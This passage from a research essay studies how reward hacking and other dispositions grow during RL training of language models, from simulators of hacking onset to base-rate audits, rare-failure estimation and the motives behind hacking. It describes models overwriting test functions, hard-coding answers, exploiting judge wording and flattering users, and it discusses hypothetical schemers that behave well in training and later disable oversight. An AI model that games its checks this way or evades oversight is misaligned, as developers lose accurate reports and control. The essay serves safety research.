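Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the *onset* of hacking, the first training step at which at least half the rollouts hack, instead of its final rate. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs on coding problems, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Most runs use the run_tests() loophole. The others show the model the example tests and ask for minimal code that passes them, so the model can hard-code the answers.

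A higher hacking rate before training didn't always lead to an earlier onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach onset. The two policies probably differ in ability, though, because the study uses models of two sizes. Stronger evidence comes from runs with the same starting model, in which the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem all changed the onset.

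Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict these differences. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither, beginning with the rates measured in the starting model. At each step, the simulator draws a batch of rollouts, compares their rewards within each group, and adjusts the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch. It uses earlier runs to estimate how strongly a success on one problem affects the others. The forecast therefore combines starting frequency, relative reward, and transfer between problems.

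The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast eight training recipes for the larger one. They compared its forecasts with real runs and tested how well five real runs of each recipe predicted five others.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
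| Normalized loss in forecasting early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The real runs did worse on the first two measures because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe, so five runs give an unreliable median. The simulator's advantage is much smaller for early onset, the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. Early onset matters to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over. The 11.3% average error also includes a recipe with a low learning rate, on which both methods had zero error, perhaps because hacking never reached half the rollouts. Without that recipe, the average is 12.9%.

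All eight recipes begin with the same model, so its overall hacking rate can't rank them. The correlation of 0.85 therefore shows that details of training matter, but not that reward covariance is a better predictor than frequency. The simulator also needs earlier runs from the same environment and pool of problems, so it can't forecast a kind of hack absent from those runs.

Within these limits, the forecasts were useful. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems that it predicted would delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems tended to make hacking begin earlier, perhaps because it left the hard problems, on which honest attempts rarely succeed, for late in training. This is compatible with the finding that including easier problems reduces hacking,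 because that finding isn't about their order.

More rollouts per problem could also lead to earlier onset. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups made a rare behavior less likely to take off, but they held the total number of rollouts fixed, while the larger groups in SimHack appear to have increased the total.

The clearest case of a rare behavior overtaking a common one comes from the runs with visible example tests. Among rollouts that passed only those examples, ordinary incorrect programs were fairly common and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Either kind of program earns full reward if it passes the examples, so frequency alone would favor the ordinary mistakes. Hard-coding may have become dominant because it passes the examples more reliably, or because it works on many problems while each ordinary mistake is specific to one.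 The second explanation would fit the leaky-suite study, in which problem-specific errors didn't spread.

### An experiment that would separate frequency from covariance

No study here isolates reward covariance from frequency. The table shows what each experiment varied and what it kept the same.

| Experiment | Varied | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, forest stories | Rewarded word and its frequency | Reward rule and prompt |
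| Prime Intellect, "silver" | Scoring of the visible task | Starting model, prompts, hidden bonus |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | Reward for hacking | Starting model and prompts |
| Khalifa and colleagues, fine-tuning | Share of hacking examples | Reward rule and number of examples |
| Khalifa and colleagues, penalty | Reward for hacking | Starting model and prompts |
| Deng and colleagues, eight recipes | Problem order, rollouts, learning rate | Starting model and reward rule |

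Khalifa and colleagues varied frequency and reward, in one case on the same model, but never combined different frequencies with different rewards. Reflection measured the frequency and reward of misbehaviors before training, but those misbehaviors may also have differed in other ways.

Changing only how often a behavior occurs can't separate the effect of frequency from that of covariance, because raising the frequency from 1% to 10% with the same reward gap also makes the covariance about nine times larger. A better experiment would change the frequency and the reward gap in opposite directions to keep the covariance constant. For example, a behavior at 1% with a reward gap of 0.9 has the same covariance as one at 10% with a gap of 0.099.

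| Prediction | 1% of rollouts, gap 0.9 | 10% of rollouts, gap 0.099 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation: initial log-odds growth | 0.90 | 0.099 |
| Vanilla growth law: initial log-odds growth | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Frequency view | Slower | Faster |

The behavior could be the use of an arbitrary word, as in the Prime Intellect study, but the word should be the same in every run. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model to use the word at different rates, check that the copies were equally good at the task, and reward the word with a bonus during reinforcement learning. They would need several seeds, and groups large enough to include the word even when the model rarely uses it. A group of 64 rollouts has about a 47% chance of including a behavior that appears 1% of the time. The training shouldn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because if the bonus were the only source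 of variation in reward, the division would cancel out the size of the bonus.

Researchers can't easily choose the reward gap of a natural behavior, but they can measure the behavior's covariance with reward on each prompt. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with pass/fail rewards, GRPO reinforces a feature if it is more common among successful rollouts than among failed ones for the same prompt. For example, if 3% of the passing rollouts edit the tests and 1% of the failing ones do, the update favors editing tests, even though the behavior is rare in both groups.

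Deng and colleagues plan to release their rollouts, which would allow a first comparison without new training. They sampled each problem hundreds of times or more before reinforcement learning, so the data should include problems with similar hacking rates but different chances of an honest solution. Researchers could check whether hacking grew faster on the problems where it had the larger reward gap, although they would need to account for what the model learned from the other problems.

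## What a base-rate audit of dispositions can predict

Developers have to train models before researchers settle the dispute, and the simplest way to forecast which behaviors training will amplify is to count how often the starting model shows each one. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as flattering users or tampering with tests. In a *base-rate audit*, a developer samples the starting model's responses to many prompts and uses a classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, to label the dispositions in each response. The developer then ranks the dispositions by frequency and predicts that training will strengthen the most common ones.

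*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short Google DeepMind post from June 2026, provides the best evidence that a base-rate audit works. The researchers took pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and compared them with the production models. The two versions behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, a programming task that gave them a chance to cheat, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions.

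If later training leaves most rates unchanged, the rates measured in the starting model are a good forecast of those in the finished one. But comparing the two sets of rates doesn't show why they barely changed. The covariance view also predicts stable rates for dispositions whose reward gap is close to zero.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found no simple way to predict which habits learned from demonstrations would strengthen or weaken in later training. It studied Tülu 3, an open model with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. Later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, but the habits generally didn't disappear. The paper suggests checking which features the later preference data favored, which would add information about reward to the base-rate count.

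### A ranking that training reverses

Suppose an audit finds disposition X in 8% of responses and disposition Y in 0.2%. X ranks far above Y because it is 40 times as common, but X has a reward gap of −0.1 and Y has a reward gap of +0.4.

Under the replicator equation, a disposition's log-odds change by its reward gap times t. By t = 12, X's log-odds have fallen by 1.2 and Y's have risen by 4.8. The table compares this with the vanilla growth law.

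| Disposition | Reward gap | Start | Replicator equation, t = 12 | Vanilla growth law, t = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.1 | 8% | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Y | +0.4 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.204% |

These figures assume that each reward gap stays fixed. If the rewards themselves stay fixed instead, and no response shows both dispositions, Y's growth raises the average reward that X is compared against. Under the replicator equation, X then ends at 2.1% and Y at 19%.

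Y overtakes X at about t = 7.5 under the replicator equation, when each is at about 4%. Under the vanilla growth law, this happens at about t = 495, when each is at about 0.9%. If a developer stops a vanilla run at t = 12, the count will have ranked the two dispositions correctly. But the developer could not have predicted from the count that X would decline, which happens under both rules, or that Y would overtake X in a longer run.

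### Adding the training reward

A better audit also scores the same samples with the reward function that training will use. For each disposition, the developer compares the average reward of responses with and without it on the same prompt. Comparing averages over all prompts can give the difference the wrong sign, as in this example with 1,000 responses to an easy prompt and 1,000 to a hard one.

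| Prompt | Pass rate with X | Pass rate without X | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 112 of 140 (80%) | 774 of 860 (90%) | −0.10 |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 196 of 980 (20%) | −0.10 |
| Pooled | 114 of 160 (71.3%) | 970 of 1,840 (52.7%) | +0.19 |

Behavior X makes a response less likely to pass on either prompt, but most responses with X come from the easy prompt, where almost every response passes. X therefore looks helpful when responses from both prompts are pooled. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so it would make X less frequent on both.

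The developer should combine gaps that differ between prompts by weighting each one by p(1 − p) on that prompt, as the policy gradient does. If training on one prompt also changes behavior on related prompts, the gaps on those prompts matter too.

Shapira and colleagues used a same-prompt comparison to study sycophancy. They took factual questions and added a cue that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to endorse the false belief in 64 of them and to correct it in the other 64. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

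They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied *best-of-N* selection, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. A single sycophancy rate for the starting model would have predicted the same change in both groups. But the test covers only part of what happens in training, because best-of-N chooses among responses without changing the model. Responses written under instruction may also earn different rewards from those the model writes without instruction.

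OpenAI made a similar comparison after training had spread an unwanted habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally favored metaphors with creatures, and GPT-5.5 showed an odd fondness for goblins in early testing. The company's audit, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without either word.

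A count would probably have missed this, since few auditors would think to look for goblins. With the reward scores, a developer could search without a list of dispositions, by looking for any word or feature that is more common in high-scoring responses than in low-scoring ones to the same prompt. A search over thousands of features will also turn up some differences by chance.

The audit should also estimate how many groups in the planned run will contain a rewarded example of each disposition, because a behavior that almost never succeeds may not become common within the training budget. This number can be large even for a rare behavior. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking rose from 0.09% to about 79% in a run with 16 responses per prompt, a batch size of 256 and 200 steps. If the batch size counts responses, the run had 3,200 groups, and about 46 would have contained a hack or an attempted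 hack even if the rate had stayed at 0.09%.

### How many samples an audit needs

For rare dispositions, the reward gap is harder to measure than the base rate. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 responses with pass/fail rewards, and ordinary responses pass 20% of the time. Disposition X appears in 800 responses, of which 10% pass. Disposition Y appears in 20, of which 60% pass. The standard error of Y's pass rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 0.11, so a 95% interval for Y's reward gap runs from about 0.19 to 0.61.

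The last column of the table gives the expected number of groups with at least one passing response that shows the disposition, in a run of 3,200 groups of 16 responses, assuming the disposition stays at its starting rate.

| Disposition | Cases | Base rate (95% interval) | Reward gap (95% interval) | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 7.5% to 8.5% | −0.12 to −0.08 | 386 |
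| Y | 20 | 0.12% to 0.31% | +0.19 to +0.61 | 61 |

The audit is precise enough to show that training should push X down and Y up, but not to forecast how far Y will rise. Under the replicator equation, the interval for the gap alone puts Y's share at t = 12 anywhere from about 2% to about 76%. Halving the standard error would take 40,000 samples. Even these intervals are too narrow if most of the 20 cases come from a few prompts, because cases from the same prompt tend to earn similar rewards.

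The *replicator-type* forecasts for Beam used a few dozen groups of scored responses. Three dozen groups of 16 would contain 576 responses and, on average, about one case of Y. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the reward gap of a common habit such as unnecessary formatting, but not of a disposition as rare as Y.

If a disposition had a true rate of 0.1%, 3,000 independent samples would contain no cases of it about 5% of the time. Finding no cases therefore still allows a rate of up to about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 responses from a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. That result is compatible with a rate of about one in 930.

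*Steering RL Training* measured a base rate of 0.09% for hacks and attempts, yet hacking became the dominant behavior within about 100 training steps. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 41% chance of containing no hacks or attempts, and many developers would have ruled out hacking after seeing none.

Classifier errors are also a serious problem when the behavior is rare. Suppose a classifier catches all 20 cases of Y but also wrongly flags 1% of the other responses. It then flags about 120 responses, only 20 of them correctly, so the measured base rate is 1.2% instead of 0.2%. If the wrongly flagged responses earn ordinary rewards, the measured reward gap shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero with so few cases. Reading the 120 flagged responses by hand would fix this with little effort. Google DeepMind similarly warns that many of the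 responses flagged by automated raters in its own user-prompt comparison are probably false positives.

### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Reichherzer and colleagues propose a more efficient way to measure rare failures. They make the failure common, measure its rate, and calculate the original rate from the result. In their main example, they fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens using a function whose running time doesn't depend on the tokens. The model fails when it uses a plain equality test instead, because that test's running time can leak information about the secret.

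The method needs two checkpoints, the model M from before the fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model N. For each possible next token, let d be its log-probability under M minus its log-probability under N. This is the fine-tuning's effect in reverse. The researchers then sample from an amplified model whose token probabilities are

log p_α = log p_M + α·d − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Larger values push the model past M, away from what the fine-tuning taught, and failures become more common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α = 4.5.

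The researchers next choose α. Over some range of α, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly, but it has to level off as the rate approaches 100%. They want a value just before the line bends, where failures are common but extrapolation is still reasonable. To find it without labeling any responses, they measure the KL divergence between the amplified model and M at many values of α. The divergence rises and then levels off, and they use this curve to infer the approximate shape of the failure rate.

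Finally, they draw and label 1,024 new responses at the chosen α. The share of failures gives the height of the line. For the slope, they use the fact that the failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so that

d log P/dα = average of d log p_α(response)/dα over the failures

They can calculate each term on the right from token probabilities they already have, so one batch gives both the height and the slope. If the slope in the example were 1.6, the line would drop by 5.5 × 1.6 = 8.8 between α = 4.5 and α = −1, and the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be about 0.002%.

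Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three of the counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. In 30 of 49 related comparisons, direct sampling with 1,024 responses found no failures. The method reduces labeling more than it reduces sampling, because the search for α also takes many responses. The tests on short expressions used about 50,200 responses in total, about 14,300 of them labeled.

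This method could supply the missing cases of Y, and so help with its base rate, if fine-tuning on demonstrations had suppressed Y. M would be the pretrained model, and N would be the starting model for reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuning had little effect on Y, amplifying the reverse of that change might not make Y more common. The method also requires both models' token probabilities, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

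Measuring Y's reward gap this way would be harder because the amplified model may write worse code in general, so its responses could earn different rewards from the starting model's. A developer could correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the amplified one. Reichherzer and colleagues use such weights to check their failure rates, but the weights can't correct for kinds of failure that are missing from the batch. On one benchmark task, the amplified batch contained none of the failing programs found by the direct count, and the weighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. A reward gap measured from that batch would reflect different failures from those in the direct count.

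The line estimate did much better on that task, at 1.31 times the direct count, but it gives only a rate, not a reward. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so it is too early to rely on the method for dispositions that appear only in long tasks.

### Reward gaps change during training

An audit measures reward gaps before training, but training changes them. For example, a hack's gap shrinks as the model gets better at solving the problems honestly.

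A gap can also appear during a run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes first training the model to express uncertainty with a five-level reward, which ranged from confident and correct to simply incorrect, with hedged answers in between. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The developers switched to three levels (correct, abstain and wrong) and told the judge to count hedged commitments as abstentions and to penalize multiple or empty answers. If the starting model rarely used the wording that exploited the judge, an audit before training could easily have missed the problem.

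The best way to address this is to repeat the audit during training. This takes fairly little extra compute, because the run already samples and scores responses, and only the classification is extra. At a batch size of 256, ten steps provide 2,560 scored responses, and a rare disposition becomes easier to measure as it becomes more common. But the classifier can become less accurate during training. In *Steering RL Training*, a language-model judge identified hacks with 67% accuracy on held-out examples before training and only about 50% during it.

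Another option is *PoEM* (2026), which combines policies that earlier runs trained on other rewards to predict what a new reward would do to a model. Because those policies are already trained, the prediction can include changes that a reward gap at step zero misses. The researchers advise trusting it only when the earlier policies cover the direction in which the new reward pushes the model. They haven't tested whether it predicts rare failures that are missing from its calibration samples, so it may be no better than a small audit at anticipating Y.

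### Traits that grow by association

A trait can also become more common because it accompanies something else that earns reward. Suppose checking edge cases has a reward gap of 0.4 and long comments don't themselves affect reward. If 90% of the programs with long comments check edge cases, compared with 30% of the others, long comments have a reward gap of (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.24.

The audit measures this gap correctly, because a reward gap doesn't depend on what causes it, but the gap disappears as edge-case checking becomes universal. If long comments start out in 10% of all programs and 25% of those that check edge cases, the replicator equation predicts that they will rise from 10% toward 25% and then stop, because no programs that skip the checks remain to be displaced. A forecast that held the gap at 0.24 would have them rise toward 100%. The developer can avoid this mistake by counting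 how often traits occur together and recalculating the gap among responses that share the rewarded trait. Among programs that check edge cases, long comments have a gap of zero.

Shared weights also link behaviors in a way the reward gap doesn't measure. In *Steering RL Training*, removing the hacks from the updates didn't fully stop hacking. The researchers think correlated behavior, such as correct solutions that also redefined the tests, indirectly promoted it. An audit should therefore also count the broader class, which here is every response that redefines the tests, whether or not its solution is correct.

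Mentions of goblins spread in a similar way. OpenAI rewarded the creature metaphors only under the Nerdy personality, but Engadget reports that the habit transferred to other parts of its models. An audit limited to prompts with the Nerdy personality would have found the reward gap but not where else the habit would appear. The developer would have to estimate that by measuring how strongly updates carry over between prompts, or by running a short pilot and counting mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations.

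### Motives that earn the same reward

Reward can't separate dispositions that earn the same amount of it. The *behavioral selection model*, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, explains why this may often be true of motives. The model treats training as selecting *cognitive patterns*, which are whatever drives an AI system's actions from within, such as a goal or a habit. Training selects a pattern for the behavior it causes, so the patterns most likely to influence the deployed system are those whose behavior during training most favors their selection.

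Very different patterns can meet this condition. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain power it can use later. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower drives that happened to work in training, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering users. If one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three patterns lead to it during training, but they may lead to very different behavior afterward. For example, a schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance, but a habit of hard-coding tests gives no reason to expect that.

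When such patterns earn equal rewards on every training prompt, their starting frequencies matter again. More broadly, the outcome depends on the *prior*, or how likely each pattern was to arise before selection acted on it. Suppose 2% of the starting model's responses hack the tests, with 1.5% coming from a narrow habit, 0.4% from a desire for reward and 0.1% from scheming. If training raises hacking to 80% and acts as a pure filter, the three shares become 60%, 16% and 4%. Under vanilla policy gradient, the narrow habit would gain an even larger share.

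This holds only if the rewards are very nearly equal. The narrow habit starts out 15 times as common as scheming, but if scheming earned just 0.05 more per response, it would catch up at about t = 54 under the replicator equation. A system that thinks about how its graders work might well find a few more loopholes than one with a fixed habit, so the prior could matter less in a long training run than it first seems.

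These base rates are also hard to use in practice because a classifier detects behavior, not motive. A developer doesn't need to know the motive to predict how often a model will hack on tasks like those in training, since the same-prompt reward gap applies whatever the motive. But behavior in new situations depends heavily on motive, so predicting it requires prompts on which different motives would lead to different actions.

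In *Steering RL Training*, the function that the model could overwrite was always called run_tests() during training. The evaluation used names chosen at random from a list of ten, including evaluate_function and verify_answer, and the model still hacked most of the time. It had therefore learned something more general than writing a function with one particular name. The result doesn't show whether the model wanted reward or had a fairly broad habit of overwriting whatever function checks its work. Telling the model that overwriting the function would no longer affect its score could help distinguish the two, because a habit might persist, while a model that hacked to get reward would have no reason to continue.

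Even with good test prompts, the starting model may not yet have the motives that matter. The behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of an AI system's motives. Motives could also change after deployment, as systems gain memory and communicate with one another. Scheming is the hardest motive to count, because a schemer that recognized a test would have reason to respond as if it had some other motive.
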